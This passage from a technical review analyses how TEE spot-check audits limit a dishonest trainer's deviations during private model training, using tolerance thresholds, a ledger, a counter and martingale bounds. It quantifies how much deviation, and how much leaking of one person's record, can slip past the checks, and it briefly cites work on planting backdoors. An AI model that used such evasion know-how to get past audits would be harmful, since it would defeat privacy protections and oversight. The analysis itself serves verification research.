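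Each 32-bit addition changes the result by at most a fraction $u = 2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. For a sum $s$ of $n$ numbers, these errors can build up to

$$|\hat s - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

where $\hat s$ is the computed sum. For 4,096 numbers of size 1 with mixed signs, the bound is about 1.0. It holds for every machine that follows the standard, in any order of addition, so it needs no calibration and never rejects an honest result.

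The worst-case bound is also very loose, because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of $n$ instead. Yao and colleagues use a version of the bound that holds with at least 99.93 percent probability under this assumption. In the example, it lowers the bound from 1.0 to about 0.06.

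Tolerances based on measured errors are much tighter. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, then compared every operator's output between pairs of GPUs. They recorded the error at several percentiles, including the median, 90th and 99th, rather than a single maximum. For each percentile, they took the largest value over all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by three to set the tolerance.

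A profile sets separate limits for the typical errors and the rare large ones within a single output. Suppose the median honest error is 0.000001 and the largest is 0.0001. If the largest error were the only tolerance, a cheat could shift every number in the output by 0.0001. Under the profile, half of the numbers must stay within 0.000003, and only a few can approach the upper limit. Ge and colleagues' check measures only the length of the whole difference, so their ledger and counter have to stop a cheat from using the full tolerance at every step.

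Yao and colleagues tested the limits by altering intermediate results just enough to change a model's answer.

| | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | up to 58.6% | 0% | up to 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Measured profile, times three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are attack success rates, and "up to" marks the rate for the most vulnerable group of target answers. For the two language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

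The worst-case formula would be hard to use for a whole training step. Yao and colleagues apply it to one operator at a time, with inputs that both sides have agreed on, because carrying the bound through a deep network is impractical. Ge and colleagues' TEE has access only to the aggregate gradient, which results from thousands of operators run in sequence.

An auditor would need stronger evidence before using measured profiles for training. TAO raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, so by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. That may be acceptable for single answers, but a RoBERTa audit makes about 1,400 checks, and at 0.3 percent per check, 99 percent of honest runs would fail. To keep false aborts to one run in 1,000, the rate per check has to be below one in a million. Yao and colleagues describe how TAO could extend to training but tested it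 only on finished models. Measured profiles also need recalibration, since a new GPU or software library can produce honest errors outside the measured profile.

### A tolerance for each step

All these limits are fixed before the check, although some steps are harder to reproduce than others. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI Workflows* (2026) tests a threshold that adapts to the case, but in a different setting, where a verifier checks the recorded output of a system of several AI components. That output varies from run to run, so the verifier repeats the task five times, measures how far apart the results are, and bases the threshold on that spread.

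This rule caught 19 of 29 fabricated outputs and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all the honest outputs caught nine fabricated ones. But with only three repetitions, the verifier sometimes underestimated the spread and rejected honest outputs.

A TEE could apply the same idea to training. On a step that needs the 64-bit check, it already has its own 32-bit and 64-bit results, and the gap between them indicates how sensitive that batch is to rounding. If the two nearly agree but the GPU's result is 0.01 away, the submission is more suspicious than if they also differ by 0.01. Ge and colleagues don't use this gap. It could not replace the upper limit, because an honest GPU may run into a rounding problem that the TEE's 32-bit computation happens to avoid. A better estimate of the spread would require more recomputations on the slower machine.

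## How much deviation can pass under the tolerance in a whole run?

If nothing limits the total, a dishonest trainer can deviate by almost the full tolerance at every step. The total deviation is then the tolerance multiplied by the number of steps. In the RoBERTa audits of Ge and colleagues, a check can accept a submission up to 0.01185 clipping norms away from the trusted reference. RoBERTa trains for 14,210 steps on the duplicate-question task, so the total could reach

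$$14{,}210 \times 0.01185 \approx 168$$

clipping norms, however often the TEE checks.

The total of 168 adds up the lengths of the deviations and ignores their directions. It is therefore the most that the trainer can push in any one direction, and reaching it requires every deviation to point the same way. Deviations that point in different directions partly cancel.

Ge and colleagues limit the total deviation with the ledger and the counter. The ledger adds up the small discrepancies on checked steps, and the counter records how often the TEE accepts a larger one. At an audit rate of 0.1, both cover only about a tenth of the steps. Ge and colleagues use the limits on the ledger and the counter to derive a deviation budget for the whole run, including unchecked steps.

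### Audits that judge each step separately

AFTUNE's TEE recomputes a block, meaning a few layers over a few training steps, and compares the relative error with a fixed threshold. It doesn't keep a ledger. In experiments, Jin and colleagues measured how far an attacker has to change the parameters to plant a backdoor, and the change was orders of magnitude larger than the honest recomputation error.

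This result makes it unlikely that an attacker could do the damage within one block, but an attacker could spread the change over many. If the change has to be 1,000 times the tolerance, 1,000 blocks that each deviate by the tolerance in the same direction are enough, unless the honest training in between undoes some of the effect.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a committee replays random intervals of a finished training run and compares the gradients at the end of each interval. The committee judges each interval separately and accepts differences up to three times those seen in honest calibration runs. The researchers tested an attacker who knows this rule and keeps all perturbations within it. No such attack succeeded on their language, image and diffusion models. Experiments like this measure actual damage, which a deviation budget does not, but they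 cover only the attacks tried.

Accumulation may matter less when an audit checks single answers from a finished model. Yao and colleagues studied whether small deviations at many operators could add up to a wrong answer, and found that they do not naturally compound. Deviations also don't carry over between questions, because each question starts from the same parameters, whereas in training every deviation changes the parameters used in the next step.

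### Estimating the total from a sample

At an audit rate of 0.1, the ledger should contain about a tenth of the run's total deviation, so a ledger total of 0.088, which is RoBERTa's limit, suggests a total deviation of about 0.88. The actual deviation can be larger if the random audits happened to miss the steps that deviated most, so the budget needs a margin for that chance.

Let $a_t$ denote the normalized deviation at step $t$, measured from the TEE's 32-bit result and no larger than the lower limit $\tau$. Let $V_t$ be 1 if the coin selects step $t$ and 0 otherwise. In a run of $T$ steps, the ledger ends at

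$$Z_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t\, a_t$$

and the total deviation, $G_T$, is the same sum without the factor $V_t$. The TEE accepts a run only if $Z_T \le K$, where $K$ is the ledger limit. The auditor wants to know how likely this is when the total has reached some value $G$.

If the trainer fixed all its deviations in advance, textbook sampling formulas would give the answer. A real trainer can adapt, for example by deviating less after it notices a check. The proof therefore treats the run as a betting game in which the trainer stakes $a_t$ at each step. If nobody checks the step, it wins $p\,a_t$. If the TEE checks it, the trainer loses $(1-p)\,a_t$:

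$$X_t = (p - V_t)\,a_t$$

At $p = 0.1$, the trainer has a 90% chance of winning a tenth of its stake and a 10% chance of losing nine-tenths of it, so its average gain is zero whatever it stakes. The running total of winnings in a fair game like this is called a martingale. Here that total is $pG_T - Z_T$, the amount by which the ledger falls below its expected value. A trainer whose stakes add up to $G$ while the ledger stays within its limit $K$ must have won at least $pG - K$.

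Varying the stakes cannot make a fair game profitable on average, and large winnings are unlikely unless the stakes were large too. In 1975 Freedman, in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, put a number on this by extending older inequalities of Bernstein and Kolmogorov to games in which each step may depend on the past. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, restates the result. Suppose that no step can win more than $R$. Let $W$ be the sum of the variances of the steps, each calculated from what was known just before that step. Then

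$$\Pr[\text{winnings reach } x \text{ while } W \le v] \le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2/2}{v + Rx/3}\right)$$

Ge and colleagues fill in the three quantities as follows:

1. The winnings that the trainer needs are $x = pG - K$.
2. The variance of $X_t$ is $p(1-p)\,a_t^2$. No deviation exceeds $\tau$, so $a_t^2 \le \tau a_t$, and the variances add up to at most $p(1-p)\tau$ times the total deviation. The proof stops the game when the total first reaches $G$. The last step can overshoot by at most $\tau$, which gives $v = p(1-p)\,\tau\,(G+\tau)$.
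3. No step can win more than $\tau$, so $R = \tau$.

Stopping the game early is harmless because the ledger never goes down. If it is within its limit at the end of the run, it was also within its limit when the total reached $G$. Substituting the three quantities gives

$$\Pr[G_T \ge G,\ Z_T \le K] \le \exp\left(-\frac{(pG-K)^2}{2p(1-p)\,\tau\,(G+\tau) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\tau\,(pG-K)}\right)$$

This holds when $pG$ is larger than $K$. The numerator depends on the gap between the expected ledger reading, $pG$, and the limit, $K$. The first term in the denominator measures how much the reading varies by chance. The second corrects for the size of individual deviations, because a sum of a few large charges falls far from its average more often than it would if it were normally distributed.

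### The ledger's budget for RoBERTa

To turn the formula into a budget, the auditor chooses a failure probability $\beta$ and raises $G$ until the right-hand side falls to $\beta$. For RoBERTa, $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.0016$, $K = 0.088$ and $\beta = 0.005$. At $G = 1.366$, the expected reading is 0.1366, which exceeds the limit by 0.0486, and the formula gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{0.0486^2}{0.000394 + 0.000052}\right) \approx e^{-5.3} \approx 0.005$$

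The budget for small deviations, $G_{\text{sub}}$, is therefore about 1.37. Of this, 0.88 is $K/p$, the total that the full ledger would suggest, and 0.49 is the margin for luck. If the small correction term is left out, the same split appears in general form:

$$G \approx \frac{K}{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)\,\tau\, G\,\ln(1/\beta)}{p}}$$

The margin grows with $\tau$ because a trainer who makes a few large deviations depends more on luck than one who makes many small ones. Raising the audit rate shrinks the margin.

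A simple strategy shows how cautious the bound is. A trainer who deviates by 0.0016 at a time needs 854 such steps to reach a total of 1.366. The ledger has room for 55 charges of that size, and the TEE would check about 85 of the steps on average. The chance that it checks 55 or fewer is below one in 1,000, whereas the formula allows five in 1,000. The formula must also hold for every other strategy, including those that react to earlier checks.

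*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains that Freedman's inequality uses the actual variation, while the better-known Azuma–Hoeffding inequality assumes the largest possible change at every step. In its standard form, Azuma–Hoeffding would give RoBERTa a much larger budget for small deviations, about 6.5 instead of 1.37.

The calculation could also be slightly tighter. In Tropp's statement, $R$ has to limit only the winnings, not the losses, and the trainer never wins more than $p\tau$ in one step. With $R = p\tau$, RoBERTa's figure falls from 1.37 to 1.33.

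### Counting uses of the wider limit

The trainer can also deviate by more than the lower limit, as long as its result stays within the upper limit, $\rho$, of the TEE's 64-bit result. When the TEE checks and accepts such a step, the counter goes up by one, whatever the size of the deviation. The proof therefore limits the number of these larger deviations and assumes that each one is as large as possible.

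RoBERTa's counter may reach 25, and the next acceptance ends the run. At an audit rate of 0.1, the TEE checks 25 out of 250 uses on average, but a lucky trainer may get away with more. Because the coins are secret and independent, the number of checks among the first $M$ uses follows a binomial distribution, even if the trainer adapts. The auditor looks for the largest $M$ at which the counter still stays within its limit with a probability above $\beta$:

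$$M_\beta = \max\{M : \Pr[\text{Bin}(M,p) \le K_{\text{amb}}] > \beta\}$$

For $K_{\text{amb}} = 25$ and $\beta = 0.045$, the answer is 347. A trainer who used the wider limit 348 times would keep the counter within its limit with a probability of at most 4.5 percent. Since each use contributes at most $\rho$, the second part of the budget is

$$G_{\text{amb}} = \rho\, M_\beta = 0.01185 \times 347 \approx 4.11$$

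The 347 steps are 2.4 percent of the run but account for three-quarters of RoBERTa's budget. The counter limit looks generous. The fully recorded honest run had 22 large discrepancies, and with a limit of 8 it would have failed with a probability of about 0.00015, while $G_{\text{amb}}$ would have been only about 1.7. But this is a single run, and other honest runs may have more large discrepancies.

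### Adding the two parts

If a run's tolerated deviation exceeds $G_{\text{sub}} + G_{\text{amb}}$, at least one of the two parts exceeds its own budget. The probability that the TEE still accepts the run is therefore at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. For RoBERTa, the total budget is $1.37 + 4.11 = 5.48$ clipping norms, with a failure probability of $0.005 + 0.045 = 0.05$.

The allowed failure probability can be divided between the two parts in any way. Most of RoBERTa's budget comes from the wider limit, so it helps to give the counter most of that probability. With an equal split of 0.025 each, RoBERTa's total would be about 5.57. GPT-2 and CIFAR-10 use an equal split.

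Ge and colleagues publish the totals, and solving their formulas gives the parts:

| At an audit rate of 0.1 | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger limit divided by $p$ | 0.88 | 7.20 | 2.00 |
| Margin for luck | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Budget for small deviations, $G_{\text{sub}}$ | 1.37 | 8.20 | 2.35 |
| Uses of the wider limit | 347 | 266 | 113 |
| Largest deviation per use | 0.01185 | 0.00489 | 0.00146 |
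| Budget for larger deviations, $G_{\text{amb}}$ | 4.11 | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| Total budget, $G_{\text{extra}}$ | 5.48 | 9.50 | 2.51 |

The calculation for CIFAR-10 is the same, except that the TEE measures both kinds of deviation against a single 32-bit result. GPT-2 has the largest budget, although its upper limit is less than half of RoBERTa's. Most of GPT-2's budget comes from its ledger limit of 0.72, which is about eight times RoBERTa's.

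These budgets cover only deviations that a check would accept. A trainer can also make full deviations, whose risk of detection follows the earlier formula.

### How much do the limits remove?

A budget is useful only if it is smaller than the total deviation the checks would allow without it, which is the number of steps multiplied by the largest deviation a check accepts. The table also shows how much deviation would still be possible if the audit had the counter but no ledger. The trainer could then deviate by the wider limit as often as the counter allows and by the lower limit on all other steps.

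| | Steps | No running limits | Counter only | Counter and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 14,210 | 168 | 26.3 | 5.48 |
| GPT-2, E2E | 6,570 | 32.1 | 12.3 | 9.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.51 |

For RoBERTa, the total deviation that can pass falls from about 168 to 5.5, a reduction of 97 percent. The counter accounts for most of the reduction because it allows the wider limit on only 347 steps. The trainer could still deviate by 0.0016 on each of the other 13,863 steps, or about 22 in total, but the ledger reduces this to 1.37.

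The ledger achieves much less for GPT-2. In the E2E task, the model turns a list of facts into a sentence, and training takes 6,570 steps. Without a ledger, the small deviations could add up to

$$6{,}570 \times 0.00174 \approx 11.4$$

and with the ledger they can still reach 8.2, so it removes only 28 percent. On WebNLG, a similar task with 5,630 steps, the ceiling is 9.8 and the ledger removes 16 percent. Most of the reduction for GPT-2 comes from the counter. A cheat who never exceeds the lower limit doesn't affect the counter at all, and on these tasks it can keep between 72 and 84 percent of what it could have had without a ledger.

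### When the audit rate is too low

Ge and colleagues also state budgets for CIFAR-10 at the lower audit rates they used in their timing experiments. With the ledger and counter limits unchanged, the budget is 5.05 at a rate of 0.05 and 12.66 at 0.02. But the 5,000 steps cannot contain more than

$$5{,}000 \times 0.00146 \approx 7.3$$

clipping norms of tolerated deviation. The budget of 12.66 is therefore correct but limits nothing.

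The ledger fills in proportion to the audit rate. Suppose a trainer deviates by the full lower limit of 0.00073 at every step, for a total of 3.65. At an audit rate of 0.02, the TEE would add only about 0.073 to the ledger, little more than a third of the 0.20 limit. Even at a rate of 0.05, the expected ledger total is 0.18, so this trainer would usually pass. The stated budget of 5.05 is below the ceiling of 7.3, but the ledger adds almost no protection.

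The counter still works at these rates, since it keeps the trainer from using the wider limit on every step. At a rate of 0.02, it allows about 580 uses. If the trainer deviates by 0.00073 on the remaining 4,420 steps, the total is

$$580 \times 0.00146 + 4{,}420 \times 0.00073 \approx 4.1$$

That is a much better limit than 12.66, with a failure probability of only 0.025, because it does not depend on the ledger. For a rate of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 3.8.

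An auditor who wants to check less often should also lower the ledger limit. If the limit is lowered in proportion to the rate, it would be 0.04 at a rate of 0.02, and the budget for small deviations would be about 2.9 instead of 11.8. However, at that rate the TEE would make about 100 checks instead of 500, so chance would affect an honest run's reading more. The auditor would have to test whether honest runs still pass reliably.

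### Room for honest rounding

Lowering the ledger limit would shrink every budget, but honest runs fill the ledger as well. On the worst GPT-2 task, E2E with the medium-sized model, the estimated 73 percent of the limit that they use corresponds to a total of

$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.72}{0.1} \approx 5.3$$

clipping norms over the whole run, without any cheating. The ledger limit has to leave room for this total and for chance, because the coins may select more of an honest run's larger discrepancies than usual. That raises $K/p$ to 7.2. The margin for a lucky cheat then raises the budget to 8.2.

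More checks cannot lower the deviation budget below the honest run's total. Even if the TEE checked every step, so that chance played no role, it would have to accept a total deviation of at least 5.3 or it would reject the honest run.

A moderate increase in the audit rate has even less effect. Ge and colleagues call their budgets conservative at a rate of 0.15. This is true if the limits stay the same, but honest discrepancies on this task would then push the ledger over its limit. If the auditor raises the limit by half, in proportion to the rate, the budget for small deviations is about 8.0, only slightly below the 8.2 at a rate of 0.1.

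RoBERTa has a much lower floor. Its honest discrepancies use at most 43 percent of a much smaller limit and total about 0.38 for the run. An honest RoBERTa step is on average about 60 times closer to the reference than the lower limit requires, so the ledger can rule out most of the deviation that the limit would allow. On the worst GPT-2 task, the average honest discrepancy is almost half the lower limit, so no ledger of this kind could rule out much more than half of the allowed deviation.

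Longer runs have larger budgets for the same reason. The number of steps does not appear in the formulas, but a run twice as long needs a ledger limit about twice as high. The ledger therefore limits the average deviation per step to a little more than the average in an honest run.

A GPT-2 trainer cannot use the full 8.2 for cheating, because its own GPU's rounding errors count towards the total. Suppose it spreads the budget evenly over the E2E run, which allows 0.00125 per step, and the honest error is 0.0008. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a rounding error unrelated to the push is almost perpendicular to it, so the lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem:

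$$\sqrt{0.00125^2 - 0.0008^2} \approx 0.00096$$

Subtracting the trainer's rounding error leaves a total of about 6.3 clipping norms for deliberate deviations over 6,570 steps. The formal budget does not subtract this error, because a trainer might find a way to reduce it.

The present ledger adds the lengths of the differences, so it treats errors in random directions the same way as a steady push in one direction. If the TEE added the difference vectors themselves, the ledger might get below the floor, because random errors would mostly cancel while a steady push would not. For 657 checked steps with unrelated errors of 0.0008, the lengths sum to about 0.53, but the summed vector has a length of only about 0.02. Ge and colleagues do not test this idea. It could fail if honest errors share a bias, which they may, since they come from the same pair of machines at every step. It could also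 fail if a trainer varied the direction of its pushes, although this might make them less useful.

### What the 5 percent means

The budget is a high-probability bound, so a run can exceed it and still pass. The random spot checks could miss every step on which the trainer deviates. A trainer who exceeds the budget has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting the run accepted by the TEE. The share of certified runs that exceed the budget can still be higher than 5 percent, because it also depends on how many trainers try to exceed it.

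If a one-in-20 risk is too high, the auditor can make a slightly weaker claim with more confidence. For RoBERTa, lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the budget from 5.5 to about 6.8. The audit itself, including the ledger and the counter, stays the same.

The bound holds for every strategy if the coins are independent and each submission is final before the TEE tosses its coin. It applies to the distance from the result the TEE uses to judge the step, whether that result is in 32-bit or 64-bit precision. The TEE's own rounding error does not count as the trainer's deviation.

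The bound holds even if the limits are poorly calibrated, because its formulas contain only the audit rate and the frozen limits. But limits that are too wide can make the bound useless. If the ledger limit for GPT-2 were 1.44, twice the present value, $K/p$ would be 14.4. Small deviations could reach only 11.4 in the whole E2E run, so the ledger would no longer restrict the trainer.

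## What can a trainer gain from the deviation that passes?

The deviation budget limits the total length of the deviations that a trainer can get past the checks to about 5.5 clipping norms for RoBERTa. It does not limit the harm, because two deviations of the same length can have very different effects, depending on their direction and timing.

Ge and colleagues measured how much accuracy a trainer gains by forging whole gradients on a few dozen steps, and what fraction of a forged step's benefit a tolerated deviation provides. Both measurements apply to a trainer who wants a more accurate model. For a trainer who wants to expose one person's record, Ge and colleagues give only a theoretical worst case, in which almost no privacy protection remains.

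### Steering towards a model without privacy

In the steering experiments, the trainer forges the gradient on $M$ chosen steps to pull the TEE's model towards a saved version of a second model, which it trains on the same data without privacy protection. Ge and colleagues tried three targets:

- the version from slightly later in training than the private model has reached ("current")
- the version whose parameters are closest to the private model's ("nearest")
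- the finished model, or for text generation the version with the best validation score ("final")

The tasks were classifying shopping records (the Purchase dataset), classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, two language-understanding tasks for RoBERTa, and two text-generation tasks for GPT-2. The trainer forged 40, 50 or 60 steps with $\varepsilon = 2$, at the points in training where a deviation had the most lasting effect. The results assume that all the forged steps go undetected.

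With 50 forged steps, the best of the three attacks gained less than one percentage point or BLEU point over honest private training on every task except Purchase, where it gained about 2.3 points. (BLEU scores generated text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human-written text.) On CIFAR-10, the best attack with 40 forged steps gave accuracy 0.20 points higher than honest training, but accuracy was 0.24 points lower with 50 forged steps and 0.21 points lower with 60. Ge and colleagues therefore chose 50 steps as the threshold between sparse cheating, which their audit may miss, and frequent cheating, which it must catch.

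Whether one point is a small gain depends on how much the privacy noise costs. The text-generation results allow this comparison:

| BLEU score | Honest private run | Best of nine attacked runs | Without privacy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, GPT-2 small | 60.4 | 60.0 | 65.0 | none |
| E2E, GPT-2 medium | 61.4 | 62.3 | 66.8 | 16% |
| WebNLG, GPT-2 small | 34.6 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 6% |
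| WebNLG, GPT-2 medium | 38.5 | 39.5 | 49.4 | 9% |

On E2E with the medium model, a gain of 0.9 points recovers about a sixth of the performance lost to privacy. Some of this gain may be chance. The researchers used one random seed per configuration, and with the small model on the same task, all nine attacked runs scored below the honest one.

The threshold also depends on the kind of attack. Each forged gradient in these experiments is chosen to make the most progress towards the target in a single step. A trainer who planned further ahead, or who aimed at accuracy instead of a particular set of parameters, might do better. For example, the trainer could average the gradients of far more records than the batch contains and scale the result up to length $C$. The longest honest average on the RoBERTa tasks was $0.38C$, so this would make the useful signal at least 2.6 times as long without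 changing the noise. Ge and colleagues did not test this attack, and present the threshold of 50 as an empirical choice for the attacks they tried. The threshold does not apply to backdoors, since the quickest ones Asvadishirehjini and colleagues planted on CIFAR-10 seem to have needed only a few dozen steps.

### Steering is easier when the noise is weak

Ge and colleagues also ran a longer attack on CIFAR-10 at three levels of privacy, forging 120 of 5,000 steps. Without privacy, the model's accuracy was 92.4 percent.

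| Privacy level | Honest private run | "Current" attack | "Nearest" attack | "Final" attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 2$ | 53.5% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| $\varepsilon = 4$ | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 72.2% | 83.2% | 73.0% | 85.4% |

At $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, the attacks had little effect. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack aimed at the final model raised accuracy from 72.2 to 85.4 percent, recovering about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to privacy. This is probably because a larger $\varepsilon$ means less noise, so more of the forged steps' effect lasts through the rest of the run.

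An audit rate of 0.1 would catch 120 forged steps almost every time. At 0.02, the lowest rate at which the researchers timed CIFAR-10 audits, the trainer would escape detection in about 9 percent of runs. The researchers report no accuracy results for 50 forged steps at $\varepsilon = 8$, so the threshold at that privacy level could be lower. An auditor would need new experiments to use the threshold at weaker privacy levels.

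### How much of a forged step is a tolerated deviation worth?

To relate the tolerance to these results, Ge and colleagues took saved states from the middle of training and replaced the honest gradient in two ways. One replacement was the best steering gradient within a distance $rC$ of the honest gradient. The other was the best steering gradient of any kind with a length of at most $C$, which is a full forged step. They measured how much closer to the target each one brought the model than the honest gradient did, and calculated

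$$R_t(r) = \frac{P_t^{\text{tol}}(r)}{r\,P_t^{\text{full}}}$$

where $P_t^{\text{tol}}(r)$ is the progress made by the small deviation and $P_t^{\text{full}}$ the progress made by the forged step. If the ratio is 1, a deviation of size $r$ is worth exactly $r$ forged steps.

The highest ratios were 1.00064 for RoBERTa and 1.00038 for GPT-2. Ratios so close to 1 are plausible because a single step changes the model very little, and progress over such short distances is proportional to the distance moved. At RoBERTa's lower limit of 0.0016, a trainer would need about 625 tolerated deviations to match one forged step.

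By this conversion, the whole deviation budget equals about 5.5 forged steps for RoBERTa, 9.5 for GPT-2 and 2.5 for CIFAR-10. Since 50 forged steps gained so little at $\varepsilon = 2$, a trainer who uses these attacks to improve accuracy gains very little from the tolerance.

The conversion rests on few measurements. The researchers tested nine deviation sizes at nine points in RoBERTa training and at three points in GPT-2 training on one task. They did not test CIFAR-10. They also used the same privacy noise for both replacements, and with different noise the ratio varied by a factor of two to three. They measured single steps and assumed the effects add up over a run. Even if every tolerated deviation were worth three times as much, GPT-2's budget would still equal fewer than 30 forged steps.

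The same conversion gives an adjusted estimate of the detection probability. Let $A$ be the total steering in the attack, measured in forged steps, and $G$ the deviation budget. If the trainer hides as much as possible in the tolerance, only the rest risks detection:

$$P_{\text{det}} \approx 1 - (1-p)^{\max(A-G,\,0)}$$

At an audit rate of 0.1, the probability of detecting an attack equivalent to 40 forged steps is 98.5 percent without any tolerance. A budget of 10 lowers it to 95.8 percent. This estimate does not include the 5 percent probability that the budget fails.

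Small attacks benefit much more. With GPT-2's budget of 9.5, the estimate for an attack equivalent to ten forged steps falls from 65 percent to 5 percent. Ten steps are probably too few to improve accuracy noticeably, but an attack on one person's privacy may need only one step.

### Testing for leaked records

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the forged steps made the models leak more about their training data. They used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out from a finished model whether it was trained on a given record. Their two methods, IMIA and SHAPOOL, each train ten more models for comparison.

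IMIA's score is the share of training records it identifies when it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-training records. SHAPOOL's score is the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random non-training record. The table gives the range of scores at $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 4$.

| | Blind guessing | Honest private runs | 40 to 60 forged steps | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
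| IMIA, Purchase | 0.1% | 0.08–0.12% | 0.07–0.15% | 0.43% |
| IMIA, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 0.08–0.09% | 0.07–0.14% | 1.14% |
| SHAPOOL, Purchase | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| SHAPOOL, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.62 |

SHAPOOL found no difference larger than 0.01 between attacked and honest private models. IMIA's scores were close to blind guessing for both, but they varied too much to reveal a small effect. On Purchase, the honest model with weaker protection ($\varepsilon = 4$) even seemed to leak less than the one with stronger protection. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2$, eight of nine attacked models scored above the honest one, whereas on Purchase seven of nine scored below it. The nine models in each group are compared with the same honest model, so an unusually high or low score for that model shifts all nine comparisons.

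These tests therefore rule out a large general leak from the attacks that the researchers ran. The tests did not include any language model or the 120-step attack at $\varepsilon = 8$, which came close to the accuracy of a non-private model. Both scores also summarise results over many records, so they would hardly change if a trainer exposed only one person.

### The worst case for one person

Ge and colleagues calculate how much privacy a trainer could destroy if it used its false steps only to expose one record. Their Theorem 5.1 covers a run of $T$ steps on $N$ records, in which the trainer submits arbitrary vectors of length up to $C$ on $M$ steps. The privacy parameter then grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon'$, where

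$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\left(4N^2 - 1\right)} \approx 2N\sqrt{\frac{M}{T}}$$

The second approximation holds when the false steps dominate.

The factor $2N$ comes from comparing one false step with one honest step. On an honest step, a record can shift the average gradient by at most $C/B$, and only if it is in the batch, which happens with probability $B/N$. On a false step, the trainer can make the vector depend on the record whether or not it is in the batch. It can submit a vector of length $C$ if the record is in the dataset and the opposite vector if it is not, a difference of $2C$. The false step therefore exposes the record more by a factor of

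$$\frac{2C}{(C/B)\cdot(B/N)} = 2N$$

In the approximation behind the theorem, the squares of these exposures add up over the run. The $M$ false steps contribute $4N^2M$ and the honest steps contribute $T-M$, which gives the formula.

For Ge and colleagues' own datasets, the formula gives these multiples of the declared $\varepsilon$:

| | Records | Steps | 1 false step | 50 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
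| Duplicate questions | 363,846 | 14,210 | 6,100 | 43,000 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 15,330 | 6,300 | 45,000 |
| E2E | 42,061 | 6,570 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| WebNLG | 18,025 | 5,630 | 480 | 3,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 8,000 |

Ge and colleagues write that the increase "can indeed reach hundreds in practical settings". In this table, only a single false step on the smallest dataset gives a value in the hundreds. On the duplicate-question task, one false step raises $\varepsilon$ from the declared 2 to about 12,000, and 50 false steps raise it to about 86,000.

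The approximation assumes small privacy losses, so its exact values are unreliable for losses this large, but they still show that the privacy guarantee no longer offers meaningful protection. Even at $\varepsilon = 20$, including a record could make some result almost 500 million times as probable. At an audit rate of 0.1, a single false step goes undetected nine times out of ten.

The theorem describes the privacy guarantee that can still be proved, which may differ from what an outsider can learn. The proof covers an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step. Someone who has only the finished model sees the combined effect of thousands of steps and may be unable to isolate the effect of the false one.

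### Exposing a record within the tolerance

A trainer may not need a full deviation to expose someone. In RoBERTa training, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of about $0.0025C$ in each entry and along any other single direction. An observer who knows a signal's direction only has to distinguish it from the noise in that direction.

The TEE can accept a RoBERTa submission up to $0.0119C$ away from its own 64-bit result, which is 4.7 standard deviations of this noise. Suppose the trainer shifts the gradient by that amount in an agreed direction if a certain person's record is in the data, and in the opposite direction if it is not. This puts the two cases 9.4 standard deviations apart. An observer who saw the noisy gradient, and knew the gradient before the shift and the noise were added, could tell the cases apart with about one error in a million.

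An honest gradient reveals far less, because one record can shift the average by at most $C/256$, or about 1.5 standard deviations, and appears in only about one batch in 1,400.

The reasoning behind Theorem 5.1 also applies here, with the tolerated distance $\rho C$ in place of $C$:

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx 2\rho N\sqrt{\frac{M}{T}}$$

For the duplicate-question task, one deviation at RoBERTa's upper limit multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 72. If the trainer used the wider limit 347 times, as the deviation budget allows, the factor would be about 1,350. Ge and colleagues do not make this calculation. The result is more serious than the corresponding one for full deviations, because the submission passes even when the TEE checks it, and the check only adds one to the counter.

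For GPT-2, the upper limit is $0.0049C$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $0.0104C$ on E2E and $0.0213C$ on WebNLG. A single tolerated deviation is therefore hard to distinguish from the noise. But if the trainer repeats it in the same direction, the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root. After the 266 uses that GPT-2's budget allows, the two cases on E2E would be about 15 standard deviations apart.

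### Would a trainer do this?

Ge and colleagues reply that the worst case does not fit the trainer they have in mind, who wants a more accurate model, because encoding one person's record into the gradient does not improve accuracy. A useful forged gradient would draw on patterns shared by many records. If it averages the contributions of $\kappa$ people so that each person can shift it by at most $2C/\kappa$, the $4N^2$ in the theorem shrinks to $4N^2/\kappa^2$.

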